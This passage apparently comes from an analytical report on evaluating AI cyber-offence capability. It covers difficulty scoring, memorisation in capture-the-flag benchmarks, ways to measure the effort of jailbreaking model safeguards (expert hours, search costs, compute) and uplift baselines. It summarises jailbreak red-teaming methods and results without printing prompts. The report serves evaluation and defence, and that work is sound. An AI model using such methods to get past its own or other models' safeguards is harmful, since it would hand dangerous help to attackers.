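Irregular applied the system to a ten-step exercise that MITRE built from the publicly known methods of APT29, a group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step, using stolen credentials to reach a second computer, scored 3.4, so every step was within a newcomer's range. The operation as a whole scored 5.4, in the medium band. Planning scored 4.2, which contributed 0.84, and the rest came from combining the steps. Under this formula, ten steps that each scored 3 would give an operation a score of 5.3 even without a planning score.

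Because of that property, an operation with one very hard step can get the same total as one with many easy steps. A model that can complete the second may have no chance of completing the first. Irregular calls the scenario total intentionally coarse and advises evaluators to look at the individual scores.

It also suggests reading a SOLVE+ score as an estimate of uplift. A model that completes a step scored at expert level gives its operator expert-level ability at that step. Irregular compares this with what that person could do without AI, but many people already have other AI tools. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which novices and technical users struggled with harder capture-the-flag challenges, even with eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025. With newer AI agents, people without cyber expertise can now solve all of them. The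 challenges would keep the same SOLVE scores, but another model now adds less help for anyone who already has such an agent. The score therefore gives only the upper end of the uplift.

### Crediting a vulnerability that nobody knew about

A zero-day that a model discovers is not necessarily a difficult flaw, because a beginner's mistake can survive for years in software that nobody has examined. *PACEbench* (2025) nevertheless puts the exploitation of unknown vulnerabilities at the end of its progression, after common flaws and then complex ones such as memory corruption. None of SOLVE's four components measures originality, so a new method scores no higher than an old one of equal complexity.

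SOLVE cannot score a search for a zero-day in advance, because the scorer has to know the flaw to judge how complicated it is and how widely the responsible code is spread. The scorer also has to know the attacker's task. Irregular gives the example of Heartbleed, a famous flaw in an encryption library. The vulnerability alone has no SOLVE score, because the difficulty depends on whether the attacker is searching the whole library for bugs or attacking one particular server, and on what the attack is supposed to achieve. A competition challenge built around Heartbleed specifies both, so it can be scored.

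An evaluator can fill in the missing scores after a model makes a discovery if they recorded, before the test, which code the model received, what hints it had and what its goal was. Hindsight is the main danger, because a flaw looks obvious to someone who has just read the explanation. Irregular notes that scorers in practice judge complexity by comparison with other challenges. An evaluator can therefore mix the discovery with older flaws of known difficulty and ask several scorers to rank them, without telling them which one the model found.

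This procedure scores only the flaws that a model finds. If a model examines a program and reports nothing, it may have missed a subtle flaw, missed an easy one or been right that there was nothing to find. An evaluator can say that a model has discovered a flaw of difficulty 7, but not that it discovers half of the flaws at that level. Estimating that rate requires flaws that the scorer knows about but the model cannot have read about. These can be flaws planted for the test or real ones that their finders have not yet disclosed. SOLVE works for both because it requires the scorer, but not the public, to know about the flaw.

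### Attacks the model may remember

When a competition ends, participants often publish their solutions. If a developer later trains a model on text that includes them, the model may reproduce an attack without working it out. The challenge keeps its difficulty score, and an evaluator who relies on that score will credit the model with skills it did not use. The relevant date is the model's knowledge cutoff, when its training data ends, which is separate from the cut-off that fixes a baseline.

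Zhang and colleagues describe a case from the NYU competition, whose researchers had reported that a version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 final. The same model scored no points on the 2023 final, which took place after its knowledge cutoff. Memorised solutions would produce this pattern, but so could harder challenges in 2023, and comparing two finals cannot rule that out.

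Cybench gives some evidence that its 2024 results did not depend on recall. Nearly half the challenges appeared after December 2023, the knowledge cutoff of every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the other seven models, nearly all successful runs were on challenges newer than their training data. Zhang and colleagues could not separate recall from skill for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a cutoff of April 2024 and solved the most challenges without guidance.

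That reassurance no longer holds, because Zhang and colleagues published Cybench in 2024 with a solution script for each challenge, so any model trained since then may have seen the answers. Irregular reports that frontier models' success rate on Cybench rose from single digits to practically 100% in about two years. Some of this must be real improvement, since AISI reports that a recent model has completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks, but we can't tell how much from the Cybench scores alone.

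A test designed to detect recall needs challenges from both sides of the knowledge cutoff, with similar difficulty scores. It also needs an older model whose training ended before either set appeared, to show whether one set is simply harder. Here is a hypothetical result:

| | Challenges from before the newer model's cutoff | Challenges from after it |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model | 60% solved | 35% solved |
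| Older model | 40% solved | 30% solved |

The newer model does 25 percentage points worse on the later challenges than on the earlier ones. The older model, which could not have been trained on either set, does 10 points worse, which suggests that the later challenges are somewhat harder. The remaining 15 points of the newer model's drop are consistent with recall. The 15-point figure is a rough estimate because solve rates do not rise evenly as models improve.

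Evaluators can also vary how much they tell the model about the vulnerability. Without a description, the model has to find the flaw itself, while supplying one mainly tests whether the model can exploit it. Cybench came close to this by breaking each challenge into smaller questions that led the model towards the flag. In the setup where this guidance helped most, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 11 of the 40 challenges with it and 8 without it, and the longest first solve time among the challenges it solved rose from 11 minutes to just over two hours. In a different setup with a single attempt, the same model solved one challenge fewer with guidance. Differences of one or two challenges out of 40 are too small to interpret. Varying the description does not detect recall by itself, since a model may remember a published flaw without being given a description, so evaluators also have to use undisclosed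 flaws.

A model that attacks a known flaw in software people still use helps the attacker whether it remembered the attack or invented it. The evaluator still has to consider how easily the attacker could have found the same instructions elsewhere. Recall matters when an evaluator uses the result to predict how the model will do against a new target, for which there are no instructions to remember. A remembered general technique, unlike a remembered solution to one challenge, carries over to new targets. Human experts work from remembered techniques too, and an evaluator should give a model the same credit for applying one to an unfamiliar program.

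### Whether human difficulty predicts model difficulty

SOLVE, first solve times and working hours all measure difficulty for people. In 2024 that was a good guide to what models could solve, as the sharp limit at 11 minutes showed. More recent results are mixed. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which tested several models on Cybench, notes that difficulty labels based on human speed "do not always reflect AI model performance". AISI calls human time an inexact predictor, because models struggle with some tasks that are quick for people and easily complete others that people find hard. One challenge in *AIRTBench* had an average human time of 1,296.5 hours, and three models each solved it in 10% of attempts. It is doubtful that those hours were all working time, but the result shows that models can sometimes solve a challenge that took people weeks to finish.

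The relationship between human completion time and difficulty for a model can also change as tasks get harder. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) compared an AI agent called CAI with human experts on 54 challenges. CAI was 799 times as fast as the experts on the very easy challenges and close to their speed on the harder ones. If a person needs twenty minutes for an easy challenge, much of that time may go to reading and typing, which take a model almost no time, so differences in human time among easy tasks may be a poor measure of how hard those tasks are for a model.

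*Mako* (2026) describes an AI system that attacks web applications and took fewer turns to solve the hardest challenges than the easier ones. The median was 2 turns in the hardest of three difficulty tiers, against 7 and 8 in the other two. The paper explains that a single turn often consisted of one call to a tool that logged in, found the flaw, tried a range of attacks and returned the flag. The turn counts therefore reflected the maturity of the tools.

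The count left out the difficult work of building the tool, which somebody, or the system itself at an earlier stage, had already done, so this does not mean that the hard challenges were easy. The three tiers contain 51, 45 and 8 challenges, so at least one of the medians depends on very few cases. An evaluator who finds a similar reversal should check when the tool was built and whether its makers had seen the test challenges, because a tool built around those challenges raises the same problem as a memorised solution. If the model builds the tool during the test, the evaluator should count that effort as part of the attack.

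Evaluators could instead rank challenges by how many earlier models solved them. That would probably predict the next model's results better, but it would not show how much a success would help an attacker. Few people may be able to solve a challenge that every model solves in seconds, and help with it is as useful as before to someone without access to such a model. Evaluators therefore still need the human scale to judge how much a model's help matters.

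## Measuring the effort needed to break a model's safeguards

An outsider who wants to use a model's attacking skill first has to get past its safeguards. Evaluators report the effort this takes in hours, dollars or computing power, but a single figure can fail to separate the effort of developing a jailbreak from the effort of reproducing it. Laboratories that certify smart cards have the same problem, and AI evaluators can use much of their solution.

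### How certifiers score the effort of an attack

The Common Criteria are an international standard for certifying the security of IT products. Laboratories use the standard's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) to rate each attack by its attack potential, a points total for the effort it takes. The points cover time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access to it and equipment, which are much the same factors as in the car industry's method. A higher total means a better-protected product.

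The EU's cybersecurity agency publishes a version for smart cards, ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), which divides each attack into two phases. Identification covers creating the attack and showing that it works, and it ends with a script that describes every step. Exploitation covers repeating the attack on another card, and ENISA assumes that a different person does this with the script in hand. The two phases match development effort and reproduction effort. Each phase has its own points for time:

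| Time taken | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Less than a day | 1 | 3 |
| Less than a week | 2 | 4 |
| Less than a month | 3 | 6 |
| More than a month | 5 | 8 |
| More than four months (only with a documented extrapolation) | 6 | 10 |

A day spent repeating an attack earns three times as many points as a day spent inventing it, so a card gets more credit for work that every attacker must do than for work that only the first attacker must do.

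The script also lowers the expertise that the second person needs. ENISA reserves the label "expert" for people who can invent attacks or adapt complex ones, while a "proficient" attacker can only adjust settings as a manual describes. Thiebeauld (2015) shows the effect in a sample rating of an attack that extracts a secret key from a secure chip:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
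| Time | Less than a month: 3 | Less than a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Chips needed | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Sum | 17 | 9 |

The total is 26. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, reproduces a smart-card scale on which 16 to 20 points count as basic, 21 to 24 as enhanced-basic, 25 to 30 as moderate and 31 or more as high. If this were the easiest attack on the chip, the chip would be rated resistant to attackers of moderate potential. But 17 of the 26 points come from work that nobody has to repeat, and the other 9, for exploitation, would not reach the lowest band on their own.

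ENISA adds the figures for the two phases together because a complete attack needs both. It also requires laboratories to document them separately, because the people who rely on a certificate have to judge what happens after someone publishes the script. AI evaluators have more reason to keep the two figures separate, because copying a text prompt takes much less effort than repeating a laboratory attack on a chip.

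Certifiers also have a rule for attacks that stop being new. When a laboratory invents a type of attack that also works on other products, the time and expertise used to invent it count towards the score only until a date that the certification body sets and the EU scheme harmonises. After that date, an unchanged card can score lower. The rule could apply directly to jailbreaks, but ENISA does not explain how to choose the date.

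The score uses an estimate of how long the shortest route would take, which may differ from the time the evaluator spent. A red team's 40-hour log may include 25 hours on ideas that led nowhere, so evaluators should record the log and the estimate separately. A certificate also covers only attackers of a stated strength. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment* explains that, under one common assurance level in the Swedish certification scheme, a product has to resist only basic attackers, and the evaluator reports remaining weaknesses only from the next category up.

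### What the second user pays

Suppose that an expert needs 40 hours to develop a jailbreak and that anyone with the instructions can repeat it in half an hour. If n people use it, including the expert, the average effort per user is

average hours = 40 / n + 0.5

| Users | Average hours per user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 |

The average suits a group that shares the cost of development, such as a seller who spends 40 hours developing the jailbreak and 100 customers who pay for that work. It does not describe any one person's effort, because the developer spends 40.5 hours and everyone else spends half an hour, regardless of the group's size. On ENISA's table, the 40 hours score 2 points if the expert does the work within a week, and the half hour scores none.

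The jailbreak may also stay private. ENISA calls full sharing between the first attacker and later ones a worst case, and notes that rival criminal groups may not want to share. An evaluator who assumes that a jailbreak will spread should say so, because the assumption reduces the estimated effort in this example by a factor of 80.

A jailbreak that takes 40 hours to develop gives an attacker access only until the developer blocks it. If the developer finds and blocks each jailbreak after ten days, an attacker who wants continuous access has to work 40 hours every ten days, provided that the next jailbreak is as hard to develop as the last. If the developer never notices, 40 hours of work give access for as long as the model is in service. ENISA makes a similar distinction for cards. An attack that takes a week is not practical if the operator deactivates a lost card's keys within days, but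 an attack that takes a year may be worthwhile if the card holds keys for the whole system. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, resemble the card with keys for the whole system, since the developer cannot repair copies that other people hold.

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the best-known figure for how much safeguards have improved. The institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. They needed 10 minutes to find one for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks performed similarly.

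The experts applied a publicly known attack to the first system but had to develop a new one for the second. Davies (2025), who works on the institute's tests, adds in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team already knew the public attack. The 10 minutes therefore cover only the time needed to reproduce an attack, not the time its inventor spent, while the 7 hours were mostly spent developing one. If someone published the second jailbreak, others might also need only minutes to reproduce it, until the developer blocked it.

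The comparison still fairly describes what an expert faced on the day of each test, since an attacker takes the easiest route available and the team reported no easy route into the second system. It supports the claim that the second developer had blocked the easy public attacks, but it does not show that inventing a jailbreak had become 40 times harder. Showing that would require development times for both systems.

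Davies himself calls time "a pretty rough metric". His team's methods also improve as defences do, so 7 hours with later methods may represent more than 7 hours with the earlier ones, and the true improvement could be larger than the ratio suggests. On the other hand, the result depends heavily on which systems and requests the experts choose:

| What varies | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
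| Type of request, same model | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Developer, recent models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

So a developer can make one category much harder to unlock and leave the rest nearly as they were. An evaluator who quotes the 40-fold figure should say which category it applies to. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much developers invest in defences. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a general test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack.

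The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the time of the report. A yes-or-no test would have scored them all the same, which is the main argument for measuring effort even though the measure is rough.

### A price in dollars

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, measures effort as the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested flagship models from four developers in June and July 2026. They assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks and wrote software to combine them. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer specified 500 more by hand.

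Each combination went through three stages for each model and each of five subject areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. It had to succeed on at least half of 8 harmful requests, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of the full set of 72. A combination that passed the last stage in at least one area counted as a universal jailbreak.

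| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 in cyber alone at $24. It also describes the $58 attack as working in every area tested, which overstates the technical results. A jailbreak had to pass in only one area to count, most of those found by random search did not work in others, and none of the expert's combinations was universal for biology on Grok 4.5.

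The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit. If 1,000 independent random tries all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or one in 330, at 95% confidence. The minimum expected cost of a success is therefore the cost of 330 tries. Timm and colleagues use a more elaborate calculation that also corrects for duplicate combinations, but any such limit depends on the size of the test. If 10,000 tries had all failed, the limit would be roughly ten times higher for the same models, so the figure is not an estimate of what these models cost to break.

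The prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They include the cost of searching for a working combination, but not of designing the building blocks or writing the tools. The $58 is also not the cost of reproducing a jailbreak, since someone who receives a finished one does not have to search. Timm and colleagues present the prices as a relative comparison for anyone without the tools.

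Most of the building blocks come from public sources, including research papers, code repositories and online communities. According to the announcement, a person could find some of the successful ones in about fifteen minutes with an ordinary web search. Timm and colleagues usually built new versions from the underlying ideas rather than copying them, because developers block exact prompts that circulate widely. The fifteen minutes therefore covers only the initial search, and producing a working jailbreak takes further skill or searching.

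The expert's combinations were far more likely to work than random ones. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, a rate about 12 times as high. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and 1.8%, or about 26 times as high. If each try costs the same, expertise cuts the cost of searching by similar factors, though the expert's own time is an added cost. Both methods identified the same weak points, ranking the ten pairs of vulnerable model and subject area in nearly the same order by success rate, with a correlation of 0.93. A cheap random search therefore seems good enough for comparing models, but it overestimates the cost to a skilled attacker.

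Timm and colleagues left out methods that query the model repeatedly and adapt to its answers, because running them across the whole test would cost too much. These methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, so the omission leaves the most doubt about the two models without a universal jailbreak.

Scoring errors also affect the counts. In a check against 600 human judgements, the automatic evaluators missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If these rates applied evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests for the evaluators to record a 75% success rate. The rates probably do not apply evenly, given how many combinations passed, but the test probably rejected some jailbreaks that met its own definition. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate or would help anyone cause harm, so the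 price is for getting a model to comply, not for getting useful help with causing harm.

### Counting computation

Hours and dollars depend on who does the work and what they pay. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count arithmetic operations instead, which are the same on any hardware. They approximate the cost of running a model as

operations ≈ 2 × N × L

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and L is the length of the text in tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters that processes 300 tokens needs about 4.2 trillion operations. Some attacks also run a second model or make extra calculations inside the target, and these are added to the total.

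For each attack, Ehghaghi and colleagues let the number of steps grow from one to ten. At each point they plot the average number of operations spent per request against the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded. The result is a risk curve, which rises early if a model is cheap to break and late if it is expensive. They summarise it by the computation needed to reach 50% success. The figures for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model show what the success rate alone conceals:

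| Model size (parameters) | Ready-made prompts: trillion operations to reach 50% | Ready-made prompts: success within ten steps | Automated search: trillion operations to reach 50% | Automated search: success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 13.4 | 98% | 173.7 | 81% |
| 7 billion | 22.8 | 94% | 399.7 | 73% |

The automated search takes 20 times as much effort on the largest model as on the smallest, while the ready-made prompts take only 2.8 times as much. An evaluator who tested only the search would greatly overestimate how hard the largest model's safeguards are to break, because an attacker would use the prompts instead.

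Part of the contrast arises because the totals include the compute used by an automatic judge that reads each answer, and this amount does not depend on the target's size. It makes up a larger share of the total for the attack that uses less compute, which lowers that attack's ratio. The absolute totals are also hard to reconstruct. With the paper's formula and average text lengths, a single reading by the judge would take about 32 trillion operations, more than several of the reported totals for a whole attack. The ratios and rankings are therefore safer to use than the absolute totals.

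Safety training can make a model harder to break with one kind of attack and easier with another, so an effort figure holds only for the kind of attack that produced it. A version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training took slightly more computation to break with ready-made prompts than the original did, 24.5 trillion operations against 21.2 trillion. But the automated search reached 50% success on the safety-trained version after 189 trillion operations, and never reached it on the original within ten steps.

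Computation is a small part of an attacker's effort here. Running the ready-made prompts against 200 requests took half an hour to an hour on one graphics processor, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. The automated search took only about one to three minutes per request. The ready-made prompts also needed little computation because other people had already invented them, and the operation count leaves out that work. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only small open-weight models, with no more than 8 billion parameters, and did not test attacks designed to counter a particular defence.

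*Fair ASR* (2026) points out a further obstacle with closed models, which is that outsiders generally do not know how much computation the target uses. The paper also objects to adding up resources that limit attackers in different ways, and proposes giving every attack the same number of calls to the target model. A cap on calls is easy to enforce and suits a developer that limits how often users can query its model. But it ignores what the attacker does between calls, so an attack that involves hours of planning and a single call appears to require little effort.

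Evaluators can use any of these units to calculate the effort per success. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per request by the success rate, then divides the result by the same figure for an undefended model. If an attack uses 6 calls per request and succeeds on 30% of requests, each success takes an average of 20 calls. If the undefended model takes 5 calls per success, the safeguards have quadrupled the effort required. This ratio describes an attacker who starts again with every request, whereas someone with a universal jailbreak only has to find it once and can then reuse it.

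### Public, adapted and new attacks

The same safeguards can look strong or weak depending on which attacks the test includes, so it helps to sort the attacks into three groups. A public attack is one the testers copy as published, an adapted attack is a fresh version of a published idea, and a new attack uses an idea the testers cannot find in public. These labels describe where an attack came from, while the maturity levels used for other techniques describe how far a technique has spread.

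Suppose that public attacks succeed against a model 5% of the time, adapted ones 20% and new ones 60%. Two laboratories each run 100 attacks:

| | Success rate | Attacks in laboratory A's test | Attacks in laboratory B's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5% | 80 | 20 |
| Adapted | 20% | 15 | 30 |
| New | 60% | 5 | 50 |
| Overall success rate | | 10% | 37% |

Both laboratories are right about their own tests. The mix of attacks also distorts measured progress. If public attacks had succeeded 40% of the time a year earlier, with the other rates unchanged, laboratory A's overall success rate would have fallen from 38% to 10% and laboratory B's from 44% to 37%, even though the developer had made the same change in both cases, blocking known attacks. Publishing the three success rates separately removes this problem if each group is large enough to estimate a rate, but laboratory A's five new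 attacks are too few.

The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI tests, is at one end of this range. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft version that uses only widely known public attacks. The researchers first gave 1,200 unmodified prompts to each of 39 open-weight models, then applied every attack method to every prompt and scored both sets of answers the same way. The average share of safe answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, a drop of about 20 percentage points that they call the resilience gap.

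The benchmark gives every method equal weight, although two had a large impact and one had almost none. Goel and colleagues note that the weak methods dilute the strong ones in the overall score. With nearly every method, at least one model gave safe answers more often under attack than without it, possibly because the altered prompt confused the model. A real attacker would drop the methods that fail. If one method works 90% of the time and nineteen never work, the average success rate is 4.5%, but an attacker who knows which one to use succeeds 90% of the time. Evaluators should therefore report the success rate of the most effective method alongside the average.

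Scoring errors are another reason to treat the gap as provisional. On a sample of attack prompts, the benchmark's automatic judge marked 17.1% of harmful answers as safe and 29.7% of safe answers as harmful. With the latter error rate, a model that never gave a harmful answer would score only about 70%. The models averaged nearly 80% on unmodified prompts, so the judge must mark fewer safe answers as harmful there, and that difference alone would widen the gap. Goel and colleagues consider the judge's accuracy too low for the benchmark's first full version.

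### Why an old test set flatters a model

If evaluators keep using the same attacks, the results will tend to improve even if the safeguards are no better at stopping other attacks. Developers learn of published attacks and block them, and they learn of unpublished ones from the evaluators. FAR.AI gave the companies an uncensored version of its results before publication, and Goel and colleagues describe their attacks privately to the owners of the systems they test. Disclosure is the responsible choice, but repeating the same test afterward mostly measures how well developers have fixed the weaknesses they already knew about.

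The overstatement can be very large. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues (2025), who attacked 12 recently published defences with methods adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the original reports had given near-zero failure rates for the defences. Those reports were accurate for the attacks they used, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence about attackers who know of the defence and can adapt to it.

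If evaluators replaced the whole test set every year, they could not compare results from one year to the next. They can keep a fixed set to check that old weaknesses have not returned, and run a second test in which red-teamers develop new attacks within a stated budget, such as 40 hours with the same tools. They should keep the two results separate. MLCommons plans to add new attack techniques to its benchmark regularly once it has released a full version, which would make the benchmark more realistic but the fixed set more important.

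Evaluators have to enforce the budget for new attacks. Skilled testers have eventually broken every system the UK institute examined, so without a limit every model would fail and the test could not distinguish between them.

### One expert and everyone else

The time an expert takes is a poor guide to how long an ordinary attacker would need. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its expert's 7 hours to develop a similar jailbreak. Experts have years of practice and often private tools, which the 7 hours don't account for.

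A single success is also only one of many possible results. Suppose five experts try to break the same model's safeguards. Three succeed, after 3, 7 and 12 hours, and two give up after 40. The median is 12 hours, which the evaluator can report even though two experts never succeeded. Reporting only the first success would give 3 hours, and averaging the successes would give 7.3 hours but leave out the failures.

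Which figure matters depends on the question. If thousands of people are trying to break a model, the first jailbreak will probably come from someone unusually quick or lucky, so the fastest time better predicts when one will exist. The typical time better predicts how many people could break the model on their own. To estimate how many people can use a jailbreak after it spreads, the evaluator needs the reproduction time instead.

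Evaluators can measure how long an attack takes to reproduce by giving written instructions to several people who resemble the expected attackers and timing them. Few published tests do this. ENISA lets laboratories estimate the exploitation phase rather than perform it, if they document their reasons and the product's developer can challenge them before certification. AI evaluators could adopt this arrangement when a trial would expose novices to dangerous material. Substituting harmless requests is less reliable, because a jailbreak that works on a lightly defended category may fail on biological misuse.

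A record for the 40-hour jailbreak might then look like this, with invented results:

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Origin | Adapted from a public idea |
| Development | 40 hours by one expert using private tools; two other experts gave up after 40 hours |
| Reproduction | Median of half an hour for ten novices with written instructions; two failed |
| Outcome | Model complied with 80% of biological requests; nobody checked the answers for accuracy |
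| Who has the method | The red team and the developer |
| Last confirmed to work | 1 October 2026 |

If the method appears on a public forum the next day, the evaluator only has to change the entry recording who has it. The effort needed by a new attacker drops from 40 hours to half an hour and stays there until the developer blocks the jailbreak. The evaluator has to rate the severity of what the jailbreak unlocks separately, because that also affects how urgently the developer should act.

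## Choosing what counts as already available to attackers

Breaking a model's safeguards gains an attacker nothing if a search engine, or another model with weaker safeguards, would have helped just as much. To measure what the attacker gains, an evaluator must therefore decide what the attacker already has. This baseline can determine whether a model counts as dangerous.

### Naming the attacker and the task

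Uplift has no single value for a model, because it depends on who is attempting what. For one named attacker and one named task, let p₁ be the chance of success with the model and p₀ the chance with the baseline alone. The evaluator can then report either of these:

difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁ / p₀

The ratio and the difference between success rates with and without a model can rank the same results in opposite orders. Suppose a model raises novices' success at a task from 1% to 5%, and specialists' success from 40% to 60%. The ratio is 5 for novices and 1.5 for specialists, but the difference is 4 percentage points for novices and 20 for specialists. If 1,000 novices and 100 specialists attempt the task, the model adds 40 successes among the novices and 20 among the specialists. An evaluator therefore also needs an estimate of how many people in each group would try.

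The ratio also has a ceiling, since someone who already succeeds 40% of the time can increase their success rate by a factor of at most 2.5. Vaccaro and colleagues, who propose the ratio as the main measure, give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest uplift that a safety study should be able to detect. No model could produce that ratio for an attacker who succeeds more than 20% of the time without it, so the difference in success rates is the better measure for capable attackers.

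### Four baselines

| Baseline | What the attacker has without the model | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed year | The tools of a stated past year, such as 2021 | Everything that has changed since that year |
| No AI | Nothing that AI provides or helped to make | The contribution of AI as a whole |
| Conventional tools | Today's internet and software, without AI systems | The model's help to someone who uses no other AI |
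| Other models | Today's internet and software, plus other available AI models | What this particular model adds |

A fixed-year baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, lets evaluations done three years apart measure the same thing. It also prevents a developer from shrinking its model's uplift by waiting for competitors to catch up. However, few attackers today limit themselves to the tools of 2021. If a free hacking program came out in 2024, a model that merely explains how to run it gets credit for everything the program does. The baseline is also hard to recreate. Evaluators can give people old software, but they can't give them the search results of 2021 or make them forget what they have learned since. In practice someone has to estimate what people could have done, and that estimate becomes less certain every year.

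A no-AI baseline assumes that attackers have no AI at all, nor any programs or web pages that people wrote with its help. This would suit a government that wants to know how far AI as a whole has changed the threat. But no experiment can create these conditions, and it is hard to decide which technologies the baseline should allow. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run randomised trials or similar studies of how AI affects human performance. One pointed out that any comparison group will have some technology, perhaps something that "used to be called AI but now it's no longer AI". Even a baseline limited to the tools of 2021 would include AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

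The conventional-tools baseline is the easiest to use in an experiment, because evaluators can let participants search the web but not use chatbots. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend it for the comparison group. It also means that one risky model can't be used to justify the next. But each year, fewer attackers rely only on conventional tools. If a free chatbot would have given an attacker the same help, this baseline still counts that help as uplift from the model under test. Evaluators also need a rule for ordinary software that includes AI. Programmers had automatic code completion before they had AI coding assistants, and a study that removes only the assistant will find less uplift than one that removes both.

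The other-models baseline comes closest to what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, and it suits a decision about whether to release one particular model. The dispute over the reported bypass of Claude Fable 5 involves the same comparison. But this baseline allows danger to build up in small steps. If five releases in a row each add 3 points to attackers' success rate, none reaches a 10-point threshold, although together they add 15. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. Every developer can also point to the others' models as a reason to release its own.

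An evaluator who uses other models as the baseline has to decide which of them count. An open-weight model with weak safeguards clearly counts. A model that runs on its developer's servers gives dangerous help only if the attacker can get past the safeguards, so the baseline should include the effort of breaking them. The developer may also repair or withdraw that model later, which would make the baseline weaker and the tested model's uplift larger.

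I would not expect one baseline to serve every decision.

Comparing a model with what was available in a fixed year is better for deciding whether a capability needs safeguards at all, because the answer doesn't change as the field advances. To decide whether one release makes matters worse, it is better to compare the model with other current models. Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control condition, the comparison group within a study, from the baseline, the reference point for comparing results across studies and years. With this distinction, an evaluator can run a trial with two control groups, one using conventional tools and one using the best freely available model, and compare both results with an estimate for the fixed year.

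### Baselines in developers' frameworks

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level for biological and chemical capability if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Unlimited access" strengthens the baseline because it gives the novice every tool available at that time, regardless of cost.

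OpenAI uses the same year again in its criteria for choosing which categories of risk to track most closely. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI's example of existing tools is those "available as of 2021", so the criterion defines the baseline by both a fixed year and the absence of frontier AI.

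The same framework uses other reference points elsewhere. For AI that speeds up AI research, it compares OpenAI's researchers with their own 2024 baseline. For cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling up attacks. This threshold gives no year, so once attackers routinely use AI agents that have removed a bottleneck, someone could argue that the next model removes no existing bottleneck.

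OpenAI kept the 2021 wording through the changes it made in 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU, and the second biological and chemical tier in that document repeats the 2021 comparison. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. The changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security, and it did not mention the 2021 baseline.

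The newer document does differ from the older one in other ways:

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Little biological or chemical uplift | No level defined | Tier 1: minimal advantage over public information or search engines, or minor help to experts |
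| Help for novices with known biological or chemical threats | High, compared with the tools of 2021 | Tier 2, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Help for experts with highly dangerous novel biological threats | Critical | Tier 3 |

Tier 1 uses a second baseline, which has no date. A model might offer little more than a 2026 search engine, which can include AI answers, and still offer a novice far more than the tools of 2021. It would then fit the descriptions of both Tier 1 and Tier 2. The cautious reading is that the higher tier applies, and an evaluator should decide how to classify such cases before testing.

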